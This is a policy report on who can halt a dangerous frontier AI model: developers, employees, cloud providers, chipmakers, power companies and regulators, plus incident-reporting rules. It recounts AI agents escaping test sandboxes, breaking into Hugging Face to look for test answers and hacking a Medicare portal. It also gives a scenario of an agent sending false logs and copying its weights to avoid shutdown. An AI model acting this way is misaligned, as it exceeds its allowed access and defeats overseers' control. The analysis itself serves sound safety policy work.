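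The claim about knowledge is mostly right, but developers may hold logs they have not read. Between July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which Claude models had got into outside systems, 北京商报 reported. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the models had internet access only by accident. OpenAI admits that before August it did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Its monitors also rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reveal what a model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

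Commercial pressure is a bigger worry. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework would let it consider releasing a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge that it would stop training if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. In July 2026, senior staff from several companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

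OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a developer will stop its own systems. The company delayed its largest run, and it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. But it paused only after its agents had broken into another company's systems or got past OpenAI's own controls, while senators and reporters were paying attention. The pauses therefore give little indication of how a developer would respond to a warning that nobody outside the company knew about, which may be the only kind available before a serious emergency.

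On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

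Anthropic is right about that. A model that never leaves the company can still attack the company's own systems or find a way out, as the September agent did. The AI Kill Switch Act covers models that companies offer to others, so it might not apply to an internal one. The developer would then be almost the only party able to stop its most dangerous model, and the employees who wanted to stop it might not have the authority to do so. The report's evidence therefore supports trusting developers' knowledge more than trusting their chief executives with the decision.

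Even a willing developer can stop only what it controls. It can't recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. Stan, citing Bloomberg, says that large models run in data centres around the world, built so that no single failure stops them, and that the developer may not control all of these centres. A developer also can't stop its rivals. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By late September Anthropic had paused non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work, 北京商报 reported, though after its own incidents and not because OpenAI had asked.

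The developer is still the best first decision-maker for a fault in a single training run, since waiting for an official would only add delay, but leaving the developer as the last decision-maker is a weakness. On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. Regular checks would help even if the company kept the decision, because they might have exposed the broken automatic stop before an agent did.

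### Stopping together

Companies have previously made individual promises to halt. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to set risk thresholds and be prepared to pause if the right safeguards were missing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them, and one company's halt did not oblige the others to act.

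On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of a proposed class of all paying customers. They argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than competition would require give consumers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

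Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, the case depends first on whether there was an agreement. Four executives who publicly say AI should slow down have not clearly agreed to slow it. But their own words make the defence harder. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint quotes Amodei saying coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman saying OpenAI would not wait for one. Altman may have meant only that OpenAI would slow down alone, which is lawful.

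If a court did find an agreement among developers, good intentions might not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers could reply that they were agreeing on a safety standard and not on how much to produce. This would be more convincing for a two-day halt during an attack than for a lasting agreement to train models more slowly.

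Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, private customers could still sue, as these subscribers did. Congress could pass an exemption, but section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already provide one. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved. Officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Unlike most of the Act, section 708 does not expire in December. However, the president must first find that there may be a threat to the national defence, and President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

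An exemption would not settle who could trigger a joint halt. If any member could, a company that had fallen behind might raise an alarm to stop the leaders, but if all had to agree, the least worried member could block a halt. OpenAI has since suggested replacing alarms with fixed thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the plan. Every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building models beyond each agreed level of ability, so nobody would need to accuse a rival. But the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how to pass it, and thresholds would not help with a model that went wrong below them.

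### A stop cord for every employee

On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord. This usually calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the leader hasn't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. OpenAI's rule for alerts works in much the same way but allows 30 minutes instead of about one, and only monitors and the teams on call can use it. A developer could let everyone who works on a model raise such an alert.

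Letting many employees stop the work would cause some false halts, but the lost time would probably be small. Suppose 1,000 employees have access to the cord and each has a one in 10,000 chance of pulling it by mistake on any day. There would be a false halt about every ten days, or nine during a three-month training run. If each lasted an hour, the run would lose about 0.4% of its time. These figures are invented, but even if false halts were ten times as frequent, the run would lose only about 4%, which seems tolerable for a company that already spends heavily on monitoring.

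That calculation fits training and internal testing but not a public service, where an hour's halt would also harm customers who had no part in the decision. There, pulling the cord should probably only summon someone senior. Even in training, an employee might pull the cord to win an argument about company policy, or on behalf of a competitor. A developer could limit each halt to an hour, record who pulled the cord and require a second person to extend the halt.

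Getting people to use the cord may be harder. Workers at General Motors' car plant in Fremont, California, learned that the line must never stop. When General Motors and Toyota reopened the plant together in 1984, Toyota had to teach many of the same workers that they could stop it. An AI engineer has similar reasons to hesitate when colleagues are racing to finish a model and the value of the engineer's shares depends on it. In September, a staff member acknowledged OpenAI's alert within three minutes, but the run still went on for more than two hours.

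## Cloud providers, chipmakers and power companies

If a developer can't or won't stop its own model, several other companies may be able to. The model needs chips, often in a data centre that another company owns, a network connection and a lot of electricity. The firms that supply these have the ability to stop a model but not the authority, and some already use that ability.

### What each kind of company can cut

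Feldgoise and colleagues call the organisation with technical control of a kill switch its "intervention owner". They find both narrow and broad options at every level, from hardware to software. For example, a network company can block one internet address or sever the links between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

A company can target a cutoff only as precisely as its information allows. A cloud provider knows which customer rents which servers, while a power company knows only how much electricity the building draws. The times below are rough estimates of how long a cutoff takes once someone has decided to make it.

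| Company | What it can cut | How fast | What else stops | How an operator could keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | One service, a group of servers or a whole account | Minutes | The customer's other software and access to its data | Move to another provider or its own machines |
| Network company | One address or all traffic on a link | Minutes | Everything else that uses the link | Use a link that nobody has cut |
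| Chipmaker | New chips, repairs and software updates | Months | Ordinary computing that needs the same chips | Keep using the chips it has |
| Power company | A site's grid connection | Seconds to hours | Every other tenant's computing | Switch to batteries and generators |

Cutting the network instead of the power leaves the machines on, so investigators can still examine them. Colgan and colleagues place a compelled network cut fifth on a six-step ladder of responses, one step before a power cut. Officials would have to reach the carriers that handle the site's traffic, the exchanges where networks meet and the firm that runs the building, because the system could still connect to the outside world through any route they missed. Even a complete cut would not stop a training run whose data was already on the machines.

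### Suspending a cloud account

A cloud provider can suspend a customer under its contract, without asking a court or a regulator. Microsoft suspended two customers this way in 2025.

In July the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, primarily because the Russian company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it (WorldECR, 2025). Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Staff lost their email, and the refiner turned to the Indian provider Rediff (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Nayara also complained that it could not reach its own data, despite having paid for its licences in full (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

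Nayara sued Microsoft, and the Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Nayara's services were restored two days later, before the scheduled hearing, and Nayara then dropped its case (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). As a result, no judge ruled on whether an American company could cut off an Indian customer because of European sanctions.

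The other customer was a unit within Israel's defence ministry. On 6 August the Guardian reported allegations that Israel's military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft announced a review nine days later, and on 25 September it disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff, company president Smith (2025) cited terms of service that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* describes the ministry as a standard commercial customer, subject to the same rules as any other.

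This cut was more selective than the Nayara one, but it came seven weeks after the Guardian's story. Within days of the story, the unit had moved the surveillance data off Microsoft's servers and planned to shift to Amazon, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*. An AI operator who expected a suspension could do the same. If a model's weights filled two terabytes, a 10-gigabit link could copy them in about 27 minutes, although finding enough spare chips to run them might take longer.

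Microsoft also had a limited view of what its customer was doing. Smith says the company never looked at the ministry's content and relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and emails, which confirmed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services. The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. A cloud provider watching a misbehaving model might likewise see unusual traffic or a sudden jump in computing but not know whether the customer had simply started a new project.

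### Cloud firms as intermediaries

In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, a role somewhat like the one banks play under rules against money laundering. Providers would secure their infrastructure, keep records of large computing jobs, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. Heim and his colleagues argued that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data. Providers can estimate how much computing a job has used, and tell whether it is training a model or running one, from information they mostly have already.

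That would help a government find the sites a shutdown order must reach. It would be less useful for deciding whether to issue one, because a dangerous model and a harmless one of the same size can look alike from outside. A customer could also split a job among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Google develops models, designs chips and runs its own cloud, so a duty on the cloud provider would add no independent check on Google's models.

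In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required cloud firms to identify foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still unfinished in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions. The House bill of January 2026 on remote access would let officials control which foreigners may rent advanced chips, whereas Heim's proposal would also have providers monitor how approved customers use them.

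### The dispute over kill switches in chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that run large AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. These two firms could greatly slow the growth of AI by refusing to make or sell chips, but they could do very little about a model already running. Nvidia could withhold repairs and software updates, but the chips would keep running without them, and missing security patches might make it easier for an intruder or a misbehaving model to take over the machines.

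In the summer of 2025, China and the United States both pressed Nvidia about remote control of its chips, for opposite reasons. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips, which Washington had just allowed it to sell in China again, contained a back door. Some American lawmakers wanted more control over exported chips. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* describes the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill of May 2025 that would require technology to detect smuggled chips and leave room for further measures, possibly including remote kill switches. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Tracking a chip's location would help officials find an AI system but would not let them shut it down.

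Nvidia answered both governments in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that its chips have any of these and arguing that they never should. Its main objection is that a built-in switch gives hackers a single point to attack. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way in and turned out to have serious flaws. It also lists machines that contain its processors, including CT scanners and air-traffic radar.

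This is a strong argument against a secret switch in every chip, but a weaker one against a documented control in data-centre chips only. Nvidia accepts optional software that customers control, such as the remote-wipe feature on a phone. But that kind of switch doesn't help when the operator refuses to stop, and Nvidia objects to switches outside the operator's control.

Mark Nitzberg, who runs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop unless it received a message every minute. This is a faster version of requiring a fresh signature every day, and Axios describes a similar 2024 proposal for chips that need a licence to run. Nitzberg's scheme would need an extremely reliable source of messages. A service that worked 99.99% of the time would still fail for about 53 minutes a year, and each failure could halt every chip that depended on it. Letting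 chips run longer without a message would prevent most of these false halts, but it would also give a dangerous system more time before it stopped.

Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argues that such controls would make American chips more expensive and make buyers worry that the U.S. government could switch off their computers. If foreign customers bought other chips instead, the United States would lose some of the influence the controls were supposed to provide.

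### Disconnecting a data centre from the grid

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can locate. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates its own login credentials and sends its owner false logs. The original developer has no control over this version. If the firm or the data centre could not be persuaded to act, someone might ask the power company to cut the electricity.

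American electricity law gives power companies little guidance on disconnecting a rogue AI agent. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules were not written for a facility whose computing could suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away. By the time a court ordered a disconnection, the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

Texas has at least built some of the machinery. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, and Utility Dive described the compulsory cuts it introduced for data centres and other large users. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* contains three ways to reduce their demand:

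- Utilities must have a procedure, and any equipment it needs, for cutting supply to customers that connect directly to the high-voltage grid after 2025. They can use it during "firm load shed", when the grid operator orders cuts because there isn't enough electricity. Critical industrial and natural gas sites are exempt.
- The grid operator can have a utility tell a large site with substantial backup generation to use its generators or reduce its demand. This normally applies to new or expanded connections above 75 megawatts, and only after the operator has used nearly all its other options.
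- Sites of at least 75 megawatts can sell reductions in demand to the grid operator, which must give them at least 24 hours' notice.

The compulsory procedure doesn't have to work remotely, so a utility might still have to rely on the customer's staff or send its own. All three arrangements cover only electricity emergencies. A rogue model in a Texas data centre on a mild spring day would not trigger any of them, even though the equipment to cut the power would be in place.

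In July 2026, the state's utility commission ruled that a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm must be able to drop its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, by opening a physical breaker if necessary. Utility Dive reports that the grid operator should give an hour's notice when practicable. The developer, Crusoe, and the planned operator, Ensign, objected that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate. Thirty minutes is quick for a power system, but the hypothetical copying of two terabytes of weights would take less time.

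The ruling could also make a power cut less useful against AI. Chris Talley, an industry analyst, told Utility Dive that this kind of site now effectively needs enough backup to run off the grid for a meaningful period, though he called that an untested assumption. Backup helps Texans in a heatwave because the data centre can leave the grid without interrupting its customers, but it could also keep a model running after someone cuts the power to stop it. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connections and kept running on their own power.

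American officials count on data centers being able to run without grid power. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that in July 2026 the department asked East Coast sites to generate their own electricity so that residents could run their air conditioning. Emergency generators eventually run out of fuel, but some sites are installing permanent plants. Vincent (2026), in *Power First*, describes on-site generation moving from backup to part of the normal supply. A site with its own gas plant might have no grid connection to cut, so an official would have to stop the plant or its fuel supply.

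Cutting off many data centres at once could hurt everyone else on the grid. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes an event in Virginia in which more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand, about the output of three large nuclear reactors, dropped off the grid. When so much demand disappears, power stations are suddenly producing too much, and the resulting instability can make other equipment disconnect too. Texas regulators were worried enough to require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances (E&E News, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). A society-wide shutdown that worked by cutting power would therefore have to happen in stages, with grid operators reducing generation as the sites disconnected.

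### Who could stop the model in three countries

In the earlier example, an American developer runs its model on rented servers in the United States, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Suppose an American cloud company owns the servers in the first two countries and an Emirati company owns the rest.

| Company | What it could do that night | Which government could compel it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Stop the model at all three sites | The US, most readily by restricting foreigners' access |
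| American cloud company | Suspend the American and British servers | The US, on the same basis; Britain for the British site, if ministers made emergency regulations |
| Emirati cloud company | Suspend the servers in the Emirates | The Emirates; the US could threaten its supply of chips |
| Data-centre landlords | Shut off the rooms that the cloud companies rent | The host state, where its law allows |
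| Network companies | Cut each site's links | The host state; the main US power requires a war or threat of war |
| Power companies | Cut each site's grid supply | The Emirates; Britain under emergency regulations; probably no fast, lawful route in the US |
| Chipmaker | Withhold new chips and updates, which would not stop the model | The US |

If the developer hesitated, the American cloud company would be the most useful firm to call, because it could act at two sites at once. It also has its own traffic records, which might show whether the developer's strange logs come from a software fault. But it could not act at the third site, and the hospitals' requests might automatically move there when the other two went down. The cloud company also probably doesn't know which of the developer's customers are hospitals.

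The US government can apply its laws abroad through these companies. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, explains that sanctions and export controls require American providers to cut off targeted customers, even when a contract promises them service. American cloud firms have responded by selling "sovereign" services to Europeans. Amazon has European residents run one of its clouds, and Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if the US government made Microsoft stop serving them. Chavez thinks these measures can slow a cut-off but not prevent it. They would slow it equally whether the US government was punishing an ally or trying to stop a dangerous model.

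The British hospitals could also ask a British court to restore their service, much as Nayara asked a court in Delhi. In the Emirates, the American threat to withhold chips may not be very credible, because the Trump administration has given officials there what it has called an "ironclad" assurance that supplies will continue while they keep to agreed security terms.

### Whether to give these companies a formal role

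The best argument for giving large cloud providers a formal role is that there are few of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold well over half of the world's cloud market. If each operator independently had a 95% chance of complying promptly, all three would do so about 86% of the time, compared with 36% for a group of twenty. These firms also have staff on duty at all hours and routinely suspend customers. A regulator would take years to build the same capability.

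However, three firms do not host every model, and because of their size, one mistake can affect a large share of customers. Few outsiders can check how they make such decisions. After the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, he reportedly lost his Microsoft email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, then corrected this after reports that Microsoft had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely. In another example, from Chavez, SpaceX needed no government order to set its own limits on Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellites.

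Chavez wants the US government to state which legal power it is using whenever it cuts off an ally, so that officials can't present the decision as a provider's own. Except in a true emergency, the government would also give notice and a chance to fix the problem. Essential services such as health care would keep running even during a full cut-off. That last rule is sensible for a trade dispute, but harder to follow if a hospital's model is behaving dangerously.

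Some cloud companies also have a conflict of interest because they own stakes in AI developers. Amazon, whose report on Fable 5 set off the June 2026 order, invests in Anthropic and supplies it. Google also has a stake in Anthropic and competes with it. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI. A cloud company that suspended a developer it partly owned would lose fees and might see its investment fall in value, so it has a reason to wait. It might act sooner against a competitor's model. Either decision could be honest, but customers and rivals would have trouble believing that it was.

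Using the power often could also weaken it. The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in June that one aim of its new sovereignty plans was that "nobody has a kill switch" over critical systems. In a survey by Proton, which sells European alternatives to American online services, 74% of respondents were worried about losing access, ITPro reported. If those customers spread their computing among more providers, they would be safer from an arbitrary cut-off, but a genuine shutdown order would have to reach more providers.

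These companies seem better suited to supplying evidence and carrying out short halts than to judging whether a model is dangerous. A law could require cloud providers to keep traffic records, answer an emergency line and freeze a developer's servers for a few hours when an authorised official asks. It could also protect providers from lawsuits if they comply. Customers should still be able to retrieve their data during a freeze, which Nayara could not do during its suspension. Providers could still suspend accounts under their ordinary contracts, but a provider that partly owned the developer or competed with it should have to tell the regulator at once and give its reasons.

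## What developers know and governments do not

An official with the legal power to order a halt must first learn that something has gone wrong. The developer usually knows first because it holds the logs, but it stands to lose money if the official acts. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security decide, but the secretary would see little of what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic unless the company or a victim reported it. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, officials learned whose system was responsible only after the damage was over.

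### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and was relying on keeping the models off the internet. The models could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they found flaws in it that let them get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they guessed might hold the answers to the test.

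OpenAI had several earlier warnings, according to its technical report. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving each other notes on the package server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the server, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July.

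The agents found another way out the next day and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports that they went from a single foothold to control of several server clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

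The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI was investigating a new alert and contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had used them. OpenAI announced its role the next day. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing by 23 July, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The letter in House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* shows that members of the committee were relying on press reports when they asked OpenAI for their own briefing.

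To prevent the break-in, an official would have had to act before 11 July, and only OpenAI had the evidence by then. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response, though warnings are easier to recognise afterwards than at the time.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government found no sign that the agent had accessed personal information.

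Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the mailbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived.

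So OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to report it outside the company, and the news then took nine days to pass through the government. Even then, officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), was already paying attention to the subject and had published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July, seven weeks before it could have known that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system.

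### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would allow seven days from when the developer knows or reasonably believes that a reportable event has occurred.

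The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice suggests reporting within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The table shows when reports would have been due if each rule had covered these incidents. OpenAI actually announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July and emailed Australia on 10 September.

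| Rule | Time allowed | Hugging Face, counted from the 27 June alert | Hugging Face, counted from 20 July | Medicare, counted from 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | 28 June | 21 July | 13 August |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 2 July | 25 July | 17 August |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | 4 July | 27 July | 19 August |
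| SB 53 otherwise, and AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | 12 July | 4 August | 27 August |

Every deadline falls after the break-in if counted from 20 July, but all except the 15-day limit fall before it if counted from 27 June. The event that starts the deadline therefore matters more here than whether the deadline is three days or seven. The June alert may have been too vague to start one, but the discovery on 5 July that someone had taken control of an internal server was much more definite. A 72-hour limit starting then would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. Even a 24-hour limit would have been too slow once they were inside.

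The state laws may not have required a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer would often need to investigate to establish this, although reports are meant to let officials decide whether to investigate.

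A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

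An incident report to California under SB 53 only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The office that receives the report has no power under SB 53 to halt anything. It may pass the report to the federal government, but the law sets no deadline for doing so. A homeland security secretary could therefore lack information that California already has.

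### When silence pays

Suppose a company cares only about money. Let q be the chance that someone discovers an incident it has concealed, F the fine, s the chance that reporting leads to a halt, and L the loss from that halt. The company reports if

qF > sL.

If a model earned $50 million a day, a ten-day halt would cost its developer $500 million. If one report in five led to a halt, the expected cost of reporting would be $100 million. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a fine of up to $2 million for each day that a report is late, or $120 million after 60 days. With a 25% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $30 million, so the company would keep quiet. It would report only if the chance of discovery were above 83%. Under SB 53, where the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, it would keep quiet even if discovery were certain.

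Apart from the fine, these figures are invented. The table uses them to compare some ways of changing the company's decision.

| Situation | Chance of discovery | Expected fine | Expected cost of reporting | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | $30 million | $100 million | No |
| 20 employees know, and each has a 3% chance of telling officials | 59% | $71 million | $100 million | No |
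| The same, plus an inspector on site who would notice 60% of the time | 84% | $100.4 million | $100 million | Only just |
| The same employees and no inspector, but early reporters face an average halt of four days | 59% | $71 million | $40 million | Yes |

Whistleblowers help a lot because several people usually know about a serious incident, and any one of them can reveal it. But they need legal protection. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, though late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A federal bill, S. 1792, would cover contractors as well as employees and, according to Congress Docket's summary, protect reports to regulators, Congress or a supervisor. After the Hugging Face incident, fifteen state attorneys general sent a letter demanding that OpenAI protect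 its whistleblowers (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

Protecting developers who report problems early makes honesty less risky for them, but a promise never to halt their systems would defeat the purpose. It might be better to promise a lower fine, confidentiality and a chance to propose a narrower fix before officials order a broad one. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some of this protection by requiring the secretary to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, and by barring the secretary from releasing the company's non-public information under freedom of information law.

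The formula leaves out the halt a company might face if officials caught it hiding something. If that halt were as likely and as long as one after an honest report, a 45% chance of discovery would be enough to make the company report, down from 83%, and the twenty employees would be enough without an inspector. Officials therefore have good reason to treat concealment as evidence that a company can't be left to manage the danger alone.

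Real companies also care about their reputations and their staff, and OpenAI disclosed both incidents although the state laws arguably did not require it. The timing of the disclosures fits the model. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, so discovery was likely, and OpenAI went public a day after making the connection. Nobody in Australia had noticed anything, and OpenAI took four weeks to send an email. But two cases can't show that money explains the difference, and reviewing billions of runs would create a backlog at any company.

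A company can also avoid the fine without hiding anything, by not looking for incidents. Deadlines start at discovery, so if OpenAI had never reviewed its old runs, it would have had no Medicare incident to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report the results of risk assessments can encourage them to do fewer assessments, or do them badly, unless the law also sets a minimum standard. The same must be true of reading logs when companies have to report the incidents they find.

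### Exaggerated warnings

Other people gain from making a danger sound worse than it is. A rival, for example, might win customers during a halt. Five senators noted in their August letter that one blacklisted Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic. If a rival expected to make $100 million from a halt, and an alarming account of real evidence had a 10% chance of causing one, that account would be worth $10 million to the rival. Knowingly lying to federal officials is a crime, but choosing the most frightening interpretation of a true finding generally isn't. An accuser's interests can also be hard to work out. The disputed jailbreak behind the June order reached officials through an investor in Anthropic that also sells it computing power.

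Developers may exaggerate too. SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) reported that some commentators suspected OpenAI of using the Hugging Face incident to advertise its models' abilities while Anthropic's Mythos was getting attention. Advertising seems unlikely to be the main explanation, since the later technical report describes security failures that no company would want to publicize.

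The accounts officials received in the first weeks were slanted, some for OpenAI and some against it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the activity on its own network, but it left out the earlier warnings and the conversation with Hugging Face that revealed the connection. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" a model "without reasonable controls or oversight" and asked it to stop such tests until it could show they were safe. OpenAI did have controls, although they failed badly. Either document would have misinformed someone relying on it to decide whether to order a halt.

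One partial remedy would be to require anyone who requests a halt to hand over the raw evidence and declare any financial interest in the outcome. Independent testers could then try to reproduce the finding on several companies' models, including the requester's own. Their results would give the people approving the halt a source besides the briefing they all share. In an emergency there may be time only for a quick check, which is another reason to begin with a short halt.

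### What outside evaluators can see

Government testing bodies such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain examine some models before release. They usually get a version to question and attack for a limited period. Testing can reveal what a model can do, such as help design a weapon or break into a network. It reveals much less about what the model is doing inside the company, because the testers don't normally have the logs. American developers have agreed to give agencies previews, but BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that nothing requires them to maintain a way to shut a model down.

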